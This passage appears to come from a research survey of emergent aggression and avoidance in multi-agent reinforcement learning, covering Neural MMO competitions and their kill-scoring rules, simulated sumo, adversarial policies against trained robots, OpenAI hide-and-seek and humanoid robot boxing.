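The reward changed from 1 per tick alive to −1 at death and 0 otherwise. This makes little difference by itself. The old return for a life of T ticks is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) and the new one is −γᵀ. For the same discount factor γ, one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, so both rank policies in the same order. The drop in the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 matters more, because it reduces the weight of an event 50 ticks away from about 0.61 to 0.08. In Gathering, agents that gave less weight to the future attacked less.

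It is unknown whether that happened here. Suarez and colleagues say that agents in version 1.3 learned basic foraging and combat, but the results they show on exploration and species come from the original version.

### The first counts of kills

Suarez and colleagues did count kills in their 2021 paper. In the standard setting, they trained up to 256 agents together on maps of 128 by 128 tiles, and the only reward was still −1 for dying. A larger setting had up to 1,024 agents on maps of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles. For comparison, they wrote two simple programs by hand. One only foraged, while the other also attacked agents that it judged weaker and fled from stronger attackers. Each kind of agent played against copies of itself.

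| Agents | Map | Average life in ticks | Kills per agent | Distance from start in tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, foraging only | Small | 132 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Trained, with combat | Small | 52 | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| Trained, with combat | Large | 57 | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten, foraging only | Small | 252 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Handwritten, with combat | Small | 77 | 0.69 | 14.8 |

An average of 1.00 kills per agent means that nearly all the agents on the small maps were killed by other agents. Each agent can die only once, so the average cannot exceed one if every death has at most one killer. Agents moved from large maps to small ones averaged 1.01, so the count is not perfectly exact. The trained agents made about one kill per 52 ticks of life, and the handwritten fighters made about one per 111.

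The agents first learned to forage and explore. As they then learned to fight, their average lifetimes fell, even though they were rewarded only for surviving. Later, they learned to pick out computer-controlled characters that do not fight back and that give combat experience and armor when they die. The shorter lives do not mean that the agents had become less capable, since their rivals had also become more dangerous. The outcome resembles the dilemma in Gathering, though nobody has tested whether a single peaceful agent would do better or worse among these fighters.

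These figures are strong evidence against the general claim that agents in crowded worlds learn to avoid combat. The fighters finished closer to their starting points than the foragers, but they had less than half as long to travel, so this is weak evidence about avoidance.

These results show little about the effect of crowding itself. Kills per agent are almost the same on large and small maps, although at full capacity the large maps have 1,024 tiles per agent and the small ones 64. Density may still matter, because most of the extra space was probably unused. Agents enter along the edges, and the fighters on large maps ended only about three tiles from where they started. Along the edge itself, the large maps have four tiles per agent and the small ones two. The two groups also trained for different lengths of game. The paper's only experiment that varied population size directly had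 combat switched off, so kills were zero by design.

Team fighting emerged less readily. When Suarez and colleagues grouped 128 agents into teams of four with shared rewards, the agents learned little until the researchers prevented attacks on teammates and added a reward for attacking opponents. The teams then split into pairs and fought other pairs. These fights are not evidence that agents choose combat to survive, because attacking was itself rewarded.

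### Version 2.0 and after

*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewrite of the software that runs about three times as fast. According to the paper, the game has no mechanics beyond those of the version 1 series, but that series had already changed a lot from the 2019 rules. *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* (Suarez and Isola, 2022) added professions and a market where agents trade goods. Version 1.6 then brought new equipment and combat (*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, 2023).

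Under the rules in Neural MMO's *Game Wiki*, agents start with 100 health and all three attacks reach three tiles. Melee is strong against agents that specialize in ranged attacks, ranged against mage, and mage against melee. An attacker that picks the right one does 50% more damage:

damage = multiplier × offense × 15 / (15 + defense), rounded down

The multiplier is 1.5 for a favorable attack. An attack with an offense of 30 does 30 damage to an undefended target, or 45 if the style is favorable. Any tool gives its holder 30 points of defense, which reduces the damage to 10 and 15 respectively. A healthy agent therefore has time to run away or fight back, and one with more than half its food and water regains 10 health per tick.

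Food has also become more valuable compared with fighting. One food tile now refills an agent's store completely, enough for 20 ticks, and the wiki's combat rules include nothing about taking food and water from a victim. Agents can choose a target or choose not to attack, so the data now show when an agent decides to leave a neighbor alone. In the competition setting, all the agents enter at the start, and a damaging fog later pushes them toward the center, which makes it hard to stay apart until the end.

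Version 2.0 also lets researchers assign tasks and reward agents for progress on them. Suárez and colleagues give an example task that rewards killing other players. One kill completes 16% of the task, three complete 58% and ten complete all of it. Kills under such a task are not comparable with kills by agents rewarded only for surviving.

Version 2.1, which Choe and colleagues used for their team games, now has the tools for a proper test of crowding. Researchers can switch food and combat on and off separately and change how long newcomers are immune (20 ticks in Choe and colleagues' experiments). The software logs the share of agents that kill another player and the number of kills. But Choe and colleagues kept the population at 128 throughout because they were testing whether one policy could learn several games. In *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement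 Learning*, Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert (2025) put only two agents on a map of six by six tiles, with combat switched off. None of these studies varied the number of agents with combat switched on and reported how often the agents killed one another.

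## Neural MMO competitions: what successful teams did about rivals

Each Neural MMO competition put 128 agents on a map, so crowding stayed constant, but the organizers changed how much a kill earned. They held one competition at the AI conference IJCAI in 2022 and two at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in 2022 and 2023. Participants submitted policies, and the organizers placed them in shared worlds with policies that other people had built, so agents had to cope with rivals they had never met in training.

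| Competition | Points for killing | Points for surviving | Kills that could earn points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2022 | 4 for one kill, 10 for three, 21 for six | None directly | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 0.5 per kill | Up to 10, depending on how long the team lasted | 120 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Only if the agent's task called for kills | Only if the agent's task called for survival | Depended on the task |

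### IJCAI 2022: nothing for a seventh kill

At IJCAI, 16 teams of eight agents played for 1,024 steps. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes four tasks of equal value: exploring, foraging, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. Each task had three levels, worth 4, 10 and 21 points, and a team received points only for the hardest level it completed in each task, for a maximum score of 84.

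A team reached the three levels of the combat task with its first, third and sixth kills, which added 4, 6 and 11 points to its score. The second, fourth and fifth kills earned nothing by themselves. After the sixth, a team could raise its score only through the other three tasks.

Further kills could still help a team indirectly, because the highest score won the match and a dead rival completes no more tasks. But the other 14 teams shared that benefit, while only the attacker took the risk. The human participants had another reason to have their agents keep killing, because AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competitions, offered a side award for the most kills.

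The rules also favored teams with one specialist fighter while the other agents foraged and explored. A team received the points for a task if any one of its agents completed it. On that wording, eight agents with one kill each earned 4 points, while a single agent with six kills earned 21.

Chen and colleagues compared four teams with average scores close to 68.79. One of them, zhangzhang, did well at defeating players but had poor equipment, which suggests that it relied mainly on killing. Another, kongkong, was strong in foraging and equipment, but its agents must also have killed players. Full marks on three tasks total only 63 points, so a team averaging 68.79 must have averaged at least 5.8 on each of the four. A single kill earns only 4 points, so kongkong's agents must have reached the three-kill level in some matches.

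The paper does not give kill counts for these teams, but AIcrowd published a "PlayerDefeats" figure for individual entries. According to AIcrowd's *Submission #187164*, an entry from the top-five team "here" averaged 9.4 defeats over ten matches against scripted opponents and 5.1 against trained ones. *Submission #182020* lists 3.2 for another team in the final round, and *Submission #183055* lists 1.3 for a weak team that averaged 15 points. The figure probably covers only the agent with the most kills, not the whole team, since the exploration and foraging figures beside it are clearly the best results by a single agent.

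The entry from "here" made more than six kills when its opponents were weak. The scoring did not reward it for either continuing or stopping after six. Some of the scripted opponents attacked any agent that came near, so some of the kills may have been in self-defense.

### The opponents and the winner at IJCAI

Participants could practice against built-in teams of increasing difficulty. The easiest were three scripted programs. One attacked nearby agents, another gathered resources and tried to flee from fights, and the third moved at random. The next level used trained agents that each acted on their own observations.

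In the hardest set, one network controlled all eight agents of a team. It received a list of the enemies that any teammate could see, with a marker showing which teammate saw each one. Chen and colleagues added the marker to encourage the agents to attack together. They trained this network on the competition score itself, so it too earned nothing for a seventh kill.

The winning policy, which Chen and colleagues call passerby, explored much less against strong built-in opponents than against weak ones. The paper shows only the agents' paths, so the reason is unclear. The agents may have been avoiding dangerous rivals, but they may also have spent more time fighting or died before they could go far.

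LastOrder, the video company Bilibili's team, won the competition. Bilibili Tech's *Reinforcement Learning in Neural MMO* describes a choice between a conservative strategy of waiting for openings and an aggressive one of dominating other teams, and explains that the better choice depends on what the other teams choose. LastOrder sometimes trained against its own earlier models, and it added a denser reward to the sparse competition score. Its network kept a separate description of each nearby agent so that it could select among them, but the account does not specify which targets the agents preferred or how much of the added reward came from kills.

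In a shorter paper with the same title, Chen, Suarez and colleagues (2023) report that two of the top five entries at IJCAI followed hand-written rules, two used reinforcement learning and one combined both approaches. Some of the fighting was therefore programmed rather than learned, so the competition is better evidence of which strategies score well than of what agents learn without guidance.

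### NeurIPS 2022: half a point for every kill

The organizers thought that the specific tasks and unbalanced attacks of the IJCAI competition had limited how much interesting behavior emerged. For NeurIPS 2022 they replaced the list of tasks with a single goal, to survive as long as possible, but the scoring also gave generous rewards for kills.

Under the scoring rule in the appendix of *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, a team earned 0.5 points for each opponent to which it dealt the final blow. It also earned survival points according to when its last agent died. The team that lasted longest received 10 points, the next seven received 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the other eight received none. Ties went to the team with more survivors, then to the team whose agents had the higher average level.

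Lasting longest was worth the same as 20 kills, and moving from second place to first was worth eight kills. A team had 120 opponents, so in principle it could earn 60 points by killing, six times the maximum for survival. Only the final blow counted, so a team could score by finishing off agents that others had wounded, but it earned nothing for weakening a target that someone else then killed.

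Three other features of the game made fighting harder to avoid or more useful to prepare for:

- From step 240, a damaging fog closed in by one tile every 16 steps. By step 1,024 it had advanced 49 tiles on a map whose center is 64 tiles from the edge, so the surviving teams ended up close together.
- Each of the three attack styles had its rock-paper-scissors advantage over one of the others, which gave an attacker a reason to choose targets carefully.
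- Gold and equipment came mainly from killing computer-controlled characters, and stronger characters generally carried better items. A team that took on these characters early was better armed when it later met other players.

### Reckless, ruthless and coward

The organizers trained three kinds of opponent for the harder practice round, all from a common starting point. They first used general rewards to teach agents to attack, gather resources and escape the fog. This produced the "reckless" policy, which fought and traded well but cooperated poorly.

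Further training with an additional reward turned the earlier policy into the "ruthless" policy. Agents using the new policy were just as hostile as before and could fight enemies on their own, but they also worked as a team.

The organizers made the "coward" policy by adding penalties to the reckless one. Cowards avoided powerful computer-controlled characters and never struck first at a more capable rival, but they still moved quickly to the edges of the map and shot at approaching opponents for points.

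The three policies had the same world, weapons and early training, and differed only in the rewards and penalties added afterwards. They illustrate that a designer can change how agents treat rivals without changing the rules of the game. The evidence is limited, because the paper does not specify how large the added rewards and penalties were or exactly what triggered them, and it reports no kill counts for the three policies.

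### How the 2022 winner came to kill more

Most participants in the NeurIPS 2022 competition played cautiously. According to the organizers, these teams saw the 10 points for lasting longest as the way to get a decisive lead, so they avoided fights. This put them at a disadvantage late in the match, when fighting became inevitable. An aggressive team could grow much stronger than the rest in the meantime. The organizers say the winner, realikun, took this aggressive approach and came first in every track.

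The other leading teams fought differently. Doublez avoided unnecessary fights and rarely took on powerful computer-controlled characters. Passerby was more aggressive, earning more points from kills than doublez but taking more damage and surviving less well. (Passerby was probably LastOrder again, because the organizers' slides, *Neural MMO Challenge* (2022), list LastOrder second, between realikun and doublez.)

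The results paper has a chart comparing the teams but doesn't give the number of opponents each one killed. AIcrowd's pages list points for kills and for survival separately, and each kill earned half a point, so doubling a team's kill points gives its number of kills.

AIcrowd published results for an early version of realikun's policy (*Submission #198877*) and two later ones (*Submission #199573* and *Submission #201816*). The table compares them with AIcrowd's results for two other teams from the eighth weekly round. All the figures are averages over roughly 1,000 matches played before the final evaluation.

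| Entry | Weekly round | Kills per match | Survival points | Steps until the last agent died | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realikun, early version | 4 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 1,020 | 10.4 |
| Realikun, later version | 6 | 34.8 | 4.2 | 963 | 21.6 |
| Realikun, latest of the three | 8 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 943 | 19.8 |
| A cautious team | 8 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 987 | 5.2 |
| A team that died early | 8 | 2.1 | 0 | 95 | 1.1 |

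Between weeks 4 and 6, realikun's kills roughly quadrupled. Its survival points fell by about 1.8, but its kill points rose by 13. In week 8, the cautious team survived longer than realikun on average but scored only about a quarter as much. Under these rules, a team that aimed only to survive gave up most of the available points.

The weekly figures could reflect changes in the opponents as well as in realikun's policy. Matches against the scripted teams help separate the two, since those teams came from the organizers rather than the changing pool of participants. In these matches, realikun's kills rose from about 19 per match to 95 and then 98, out of a possible 120, so the policy itself had evidently become much deadlier. All three versions earned the full 10 survival points.

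Few entrants killed on that scale. Another participant's late entry, listed on AIcrowd, won 80% of its matches against the scripted teams with an average of 2.5 kills. A team could do well against weak opponents by outliving them.

The extra kills did not help against every kind of opponent. Facing the organizers' trained teams, the early version of realikun's policy made about 18 kills per match, earned 8.6 survival points and won all ten matches. The week 6 version made 25 kills but earned only 5 survival points. Its total score was the same, but it won only seven matches. The latest of the three versions made 22 kills, earned 2.1 survival points and won six. Ten matches are too few for a firm comparison, but the pattern fits the organizers' explanation that aggression worked best when most other teams were trying to avoid a fight.

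The organizers also write that an aggressive policy of this kind could defeat all the other agents and survive to the end. A team that outlasts everyone receives 10 survival points, and realikun averaged 3.5 in week 8, so it did this in at most about a third of that week's matches. It came closer in one of the daily rounds, where it averaged 42 kills over 110 matches and almost always lasted longest, perhaps because it met weaker opponents that day.

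A policy's kill count depends heavily on its opponents. AIcrowd's *Submission #197092* tracks a single entry over eight weekly rounds, in which the entry stayed the same but its opponents changed. Its kills per match fell from 1.6 in the first week to 0.4 in the eighth, and its survival points fell from 2.1 to 0.2. The drop in kills therefore doesn't show that the agents had become more peaceful.

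Kill totals also don't show how fast a team kills. The team that died early in week 8 made twice as many kills as the cautious team in a tenth of the time, but finished with about a fifth of the score.

### NeurIPS 2023: a different task for each agent

In 2023 the organizers gave each agent its own task at the start of an episode and ranked policies by the share of tasks completed. Tasks covered survival, combat, exploration, skills, items and trade. A kill now helped an agent directly only if its task required one. For an agent with a trading task, a rival was at most an obstacle and might buy the agent's goods.

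*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes 63 evaluation tasks that concentrated on difficult goals. Participants could train on 1,297 other tasks, few of which closely matched the evaluation tasks. The teams Takeru and Yao Feng shared first place, completing 25.2% and 24.9% of tasks in the final. Saidinesh came third with 12.6%, and the organizers' baseline completed 6.4%.

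In the preliminary round, a single policy controlled all 128 agents, so every agent it killed was one of its own and left a task unfinished. In the final, nine policies controlled 14 agents each, and two untrained agents filled the remaining places. Killing a neighbor there usually stopped another team's agent from completing its task. Indiscriminate killing might have helped a policy in the final, but the policy would have scored badly in the preliminary round, which decided who reached the final.

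Takeru's completion rate rose from 17.1% in the preliminary round to 25.2% in the final. Choe and colleagues point out that strong opponents can interfere with an agent's task, and in the preliminary round all of Takeru's opponents were as strong as Takeru. They may have interfered by killing or by taking food and items first, but the completion rates do not distinguish between the two.

Staying alive appears to have mattered for nearly all the tasks. Across 86 submissions, the ranking by average lifespan correlated at 0.91 with the ranking by tasks completed. Longer lifespans may not have caused the higher task completion, since a policy that is good at foraging and fighting will tend to do well on both measures. The correlation also comes from the preliminary round, where a policy that killed its neighbors shortened its own average lifespan.

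### What the 2023 teams rewarded

The leading teams of 2023 described their training rewards in some detail, and several of them paid agents for fighting whatever their task was.

Yao Feng rewarded agents in proportion to the damage they inflicted, to encourage attacks. The agents also gained reward when their health rose and lost it when their health fell, which made fights in which they were hurt less rewarding. Yao Feng disabled attacks on neutral computer-controlled characters after observing that fights with them frequently killed the agents.

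Takeru kept a baseline reward for causing many different kinds of event, including dealing damage, using items and trading. The team found that it helped agents learn general skills that they could apply to the harder tasks. Takeru also tried an extra reward for attacking in tasks where attacks help to build a skill. In another experiment, the team discouraged agents from damaging other players to try to make them live longer. Neither change significantly improved results.

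That second experiment is the closest the three competitions came to a direct test of restraint. It suggests that discouraging attacks on players gave no large advantage, at least with the penalty Takeru chose. But Takeru reports the result in a single sentence, without the size of the penalty or its effect on lifespans and kills, so the agents may have fought just as much as before.

Saidinesh added a bonus of 0.00056 for each kill. The bonus for harvesting an item was 0.01, about 18 times as much, and the bonus for giving items or gold to another player was 0.03. With these bonuses, an agent had little reason to seek kills unless its task required them. Saidinesh also let agents exchange information about their tasks, although the competition scored each agent separately.

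Mori, which finished fourth, borrowed parts of its reward from realikun's winning design of the year before. Its agents received 3 for completing a task, plus or minus 0.005 for each point of health gained or lost. A coding error also gave them 0.02 for dying, which the team had meant to penalize. That bonus was small compared with the task reward and evidently did not ruin the policy. Jimyhzhu, which finished fifth, left the default reward unchanged.

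Both winning teams rewarded damage directly, so their agents did not fight only as a means to other goals. The teams say little about whom their agents attacked or whether they attacked in groups. The baseline network could select a target from the agents in view, but none of the five accounts reports whether the trained agents preferred weak, wounded or nearby targets.

Choe and colleagues publish no kill counts for 2023 and no separate completion rate for combat tasks. The most useful comparison would be between the number of kills by agents whose tasks did not involve combat and the number by agents that had to kill to succeed.

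## Simulated sumo and other physical contests

In Neural MMO, an agent attacks by picking an option from a list, and the game calculates the damage. Agents in physical simulations control only their own joints, so they have to learn to stand and move before they can knock anyone down. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated robots by self-play in four contests, including sumo wrestling. Sumo requires the agents to fight, but the researchers did not reward any particular technique, so the informative result is how the agents beat each other.

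### Two bodies and four contests

One of the two bodies is an "ant" with four legs and eight motorized joints, and the other is a humanoid with 17. Each agent observes its own joints, the forces acting on its body, and its opponent's position and joint angles. The contests are:

- **Run to Goal.** Two agents start face to face, with their goals on opposite sides. The first to reach its goal wins.
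- **You Shall Not Pass.** One agent tries to cross to the other side while the other tries to block it without falling over.
- **Sumo.** On a round platform, each agent tries to knock the other to the ground or push it out of the ring.
- **Kick and Defend.** One agent shoots a ball at a goal and the other defends it.

The basic reward is 1,000 points for winning and −1,000 for losing. In sumo, each agent also receives −1,000 for a draw. If an attack succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to defeat, its expected reward is 2,000p − 1,000. This is better than a draw for any p above zero, so an agent heading for a draw should attack however poor its chances are. The discount factor of 0.995 weakens this incentive somewhat, because a penalty 500 steps away counts for only about 8% as much as an immediate one. An agent can therefore gain a little by postponing a bad result.

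### Standing first, then fighting

A humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps and almost never wins by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary reward:

reward at step t = α × early reward + (1 − α) × match result (last step only)

The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. The early reward typically lasted for 10–15% of training. In sumo, it gave a humanoid 5 points per step for keeping its body above a certain height and subtracted 5 if the body sank below it. It also subtracted the humanoid's distance from the center of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact. It gave no points for hitting the opponent, and the impact penalty, if anything, discouraged collisions.

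The researchers also trained agents that kept the early reward throughout. In sumo, these agents learned only to stand and move toward the center, and they lost by a clear margin to agents whose early reward had faded out. The fighting skills therefore came mainly from training on the match result.

The choice of training opponents mattered too. When agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one of the pair often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues had more success with randomly chosen past versions. To find out how far back to choose from, they trained four sumo agents for each body and had them play one another. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three.

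| Opponents used in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The researchers suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent on a small platform, while an untrained humanoid falls over by itself, so its opponent learns nothing. About a fifth of the matches ended in draws, even though a draw carried the same penalty as a defeat. The agents in those matches may have been willing to fight but unable to finish.

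### Head-butts, sidesteps and ducking

Sumo humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In another training run, one agent charged at its opponent, which stepped aside at the edge of the ring. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. In Kick and Defend, the kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball, apparently to mislead the defender. Bansal and colleagues also list tackling among the learned skills.

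Run to Goal comes closest to offering a choice between fighting and avoidance, since an agent can win by being faster. Ants blocked their opponents and used their legs to topple them. Humanoids ran for their goals and tried to avoid each other, though they occasionally collided. The difference may be due to stability, since a two-legged runner is more likely than an ant to fall in a collision it causes.

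These descriptions come from watching the trained agents, and they show only that the tactics can emerge. The researchers did not count how often each tactic occurred, and runs with different random starting points often produced different behavior.

Some of the skills were also useful without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues placed a humanoid sumo wrestler alone in the ring and hit it with gusts of simulated wind, which it had never encountered. Under the weakest gusts it lasted an average of 372 time steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned only to walk. Under the strongest gusts, the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison somewhat favors the wrestler, which only had to stand still while the other humanoid was walking. Even so, the result suggests that the agents learned some balance by fighting.

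### RoboSumo and two against one

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) used a new version of the contest, RoboSumo, to test how quickly agents adjust to an improving opponent. Its robots are the four-legged Ant, the six-legged Bug and the eight-legged Spider. When the robots had equal masses, Bug beat Spider in 90% of matches. To make the matches more even, the researchers made Spider almost four times as heavy and Ant 30% heavier.

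RoboSumo also rewarded aggression directly. Agents earned points for moving toward the opponent and for hitting it. The reward for a hit was proportional to the square of the force on the opponent's torso. Agents lost points while the opponent stayed near the center of the ring. Charging and striking in RoboSumo are therefore weaker evidence of emergence than the same behavior in the original sumo contest.

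In the main test, agents faced an opponent whose policy improved over 100 rounds of three matches each. Some agents had trained by meta-learning, which prepares a network to improve its play after a few updates based on recent matches. These agents had the highest average win rate in eight of the nine pairings of robot types. In Ant against Ant, for example, they won 44% of the time over the last 25 rounds, compared with 30% for agents that continued ordinary training. Ordinary training also gave agents enough experience to compete when each round had more than about 50 matches.

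Al-Shedivat and colleagues then set up a population of 1,050 agents. They paired agents at random, deleted the losers and duplicated the winners, and repeated this ten times. Agents trained by meta-learning came to dominate. The agents received no reward for remaining in the population.

*Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) introduces TripleSumo, an extension of RoboSumo to three robots. Ant and Bug form a team against Spider, which can exert more force than either of them. A match ends as soon as any robot leaves the arena, so the team loses if Spider pushes out just one of its members. Ant and Spider had already learned to fight each other, and only Bug learned during the main experiment.

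Wang and colleagues scored each match as 1 for a team win, −1 for a loss and 0 if time ran out. The rolling average score began below zero and rose during training. In 20,000 test matches, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.47, which corresponds to winning between 58% and 74% of matches if none ran out of time, and fewer if some did.

The researchers chose Ant as Bug's partner against Spider, and gave Bug points whenever either partner moved toward Spider or Spider retreated. They propose a version in which three or more robots choose their own partners and fight until only one remains. That game would show whether agents gang up without a reward for doing so, and what happens to an alliance once the common opponent is gone.

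The three sumo games also differ in how strong an incentive they give agents to break a stalemate. The last column below gives the chance of winning above which attacking is better than a draw, ignoring discounting and the extra rewards for movement and contact.

| Game | Win | Loss | Draw | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sumo | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | Above 0% |
| RoboSumo | 2,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 | Above 25% |
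| TripleSumo | 500 | −400 | 0 | Above 44% |

An agent may attack recklessly in one game and hold back in another only because the designers scored draws differently. *HARL-A* (2025), a set of contests for teams of simulated robots, gives no reward for a draw in its sumo game. Its four-legged robots learn to walk, then to push a block out of the ring, before they face opponents.

### Making a trained opponent collapse

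An agent can also disable an opponent without overpowering it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new agents, or adversaries, to beat agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. The released agents, or victims, no longer learned. The adversaries had no access to the victims' networks and were rewarded only for the result of the match. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed.

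In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86% of games against the runner, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the sight of the adversary caused the fall, Gleave and colleagues hid its movements by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, the same change increased the runner's losses from 47% to 78% of games. The adversary evidently won by taking body positions that threw off the runner's policy.

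Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They won between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend, so that contest is weaker evidence that something more than unfamiliarity was involved.

The results in sumo were more mixed, because an adversary that lies down loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. In 88% of matches, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less than the best of the ordinary trained opponents. The attack also worked poorly when both agents had ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when they observe more details of the opponent's body, since an adversary can then manipulate more of what they see. A humanoid's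 position takes 24 numbers to describe, compared with 15 for an ant's.

A small rule change also made such attacks more rewarding in sumo. Bansal and colleagues had counted a fall before any contact as a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the agent that fell.

Further training only partly protected the runner in You Shall Not Pass. After practicing against the adversary, the runner lost to it about 10% of the time instead of 87%, but forgot how to play against normal blockers. A runner that practiced against both kinds of blocker forgot less. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries tripped the runner by lying in its path, so the extra training had at least forced adversaries to make physical contact.

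Win rates in self-play can therefore hide serious weaknesses. Researchers have continued to look for these weaknesses in the same humanoid sumo contest. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to compare possible reward functions for one of the wrestlers, based on how that wrestler's win rate changed during training.

### Barricades in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game from OpenAI in which agents could not injure or remove one another. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received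 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents earned no points for moving or locking objects.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter.

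The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter. This was possible because the physics let an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

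Sheltering is a form of avoidance, but locking the ramps also disables the seekers, who can still move but no longer have the tools they need. In a simpler version of the game, where nobody could lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into a room and blocked the doors with boxes.

Baker and colleagues saw agents disable their opponents more directly in a game about food. Two seekers earned 3 points each for every piece of food that either collected, and three hiders lost the corresponding amount. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 of 200 steps, and the hiders could not move during the last 60. The hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes, although the researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box once the others had moved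 clear.

The rules required the teams to compete for food, but did not require them to trap anyone. The food was spread over a large area, so enclosing two seekers probably took less work than enclosing all of it. The seekers also could not move, which made them easy to push. The strategy took about 70 billion steps of experience to emerge, or half that when the researchers removed a penalty for hiders that came too close to the walls. Without the penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers.

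Hiders built forts around the food when they could eat it themselves and earned points for staying hidden. When the food could appear over too wide an area, they ignored it and built a small shelter for themselves.

### Humanoid boxing in 2026

Recent work has moved from simplified bodies to models of real robots, and in some cases to the robots themselves. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated Unitree G1 robots, humanoids with 29 controllable joints, to box each other. A bout ends when any part of a robot other than its feet touches the ground.

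Yin and colleagues recorded professional boxers, obtaining about 30 minutes of movement including mirrored copies, and trained a controller to make the robots reproduce it. They then compressed the movements into a code of 32 numbers. The boxing policy chooses a code, and the controller turns it into joint movements, so even exploratory actions tend to resemble boxing. The policy first practiced on an opponent that stood still, earning rewards for approaching it and landing hits, and then moved on to self-play.

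The finished policy won 76% of simulated bouts against a version trained only against its latest opponent, and 84% against a version trained against a fixed opponent. It won every bout against agents that had learned to control the joints directly. When those agents were also rewarded for moving like the recorded boxers, the finished policy still won 92.5% of bouts.

The researchers also measured the share of time a robot spent within striking distance of its opponent and facing it. This was 82% for the finished policy, 50% for the one trained against a fixed opponent, and 12% for one that skipped the practice stage. Agents that started with self-play alone landed so few punches that they had little success to learn from. Avoiding the opponent counts as poor boxing on this measure, although it could be a sensible choice in a survival world.

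Yin and colleagues then ran their policies on two real G1 robots, which boxed without a person choosing their moves. A motion-capture system gave each robot the other's position. The demonstration shows that the robots could exchange blows and stay balanced, but the researchers report no win rates for these bouts.

Agents can learn to box in simulation without recorded movements. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained agents this way in ant sumo, ant fencing, air hockey and G1 boxing. In boxing, a robot wins by doing more damage to its opponent's head and torso. Each agent has two policies, one that chooses among five or six skills and one that learns how to carry them out. The opponent in each match was the latest saved version with 60–80% probability, and otherwise an older one.

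The final boxing policy won more than 80% of matches against every earlier saved version, which suggests that it was still improving when training stopped. In ant sumo, four people played five matches each against the final policy and won two of the 20. People could also choose the skills themselves to steer a robot through a maze or push a cube. As in the wind test, movements learned in combat were useful for other purposes.

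Other recent systems rely more on simulation or people for the fighting. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) demonstrates combat between two simulated robots, using 502 recorded clips of fighting movements. *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games* (2026) applies learned techniques to virtual opponents for human players. *RPG* (2026) describes a real G1 robot that has learned to perform fighting moves and switch smoothly between them, but a person selects each move with a game controller and decides when and whom to strike.

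## Capture the flag in Quake III

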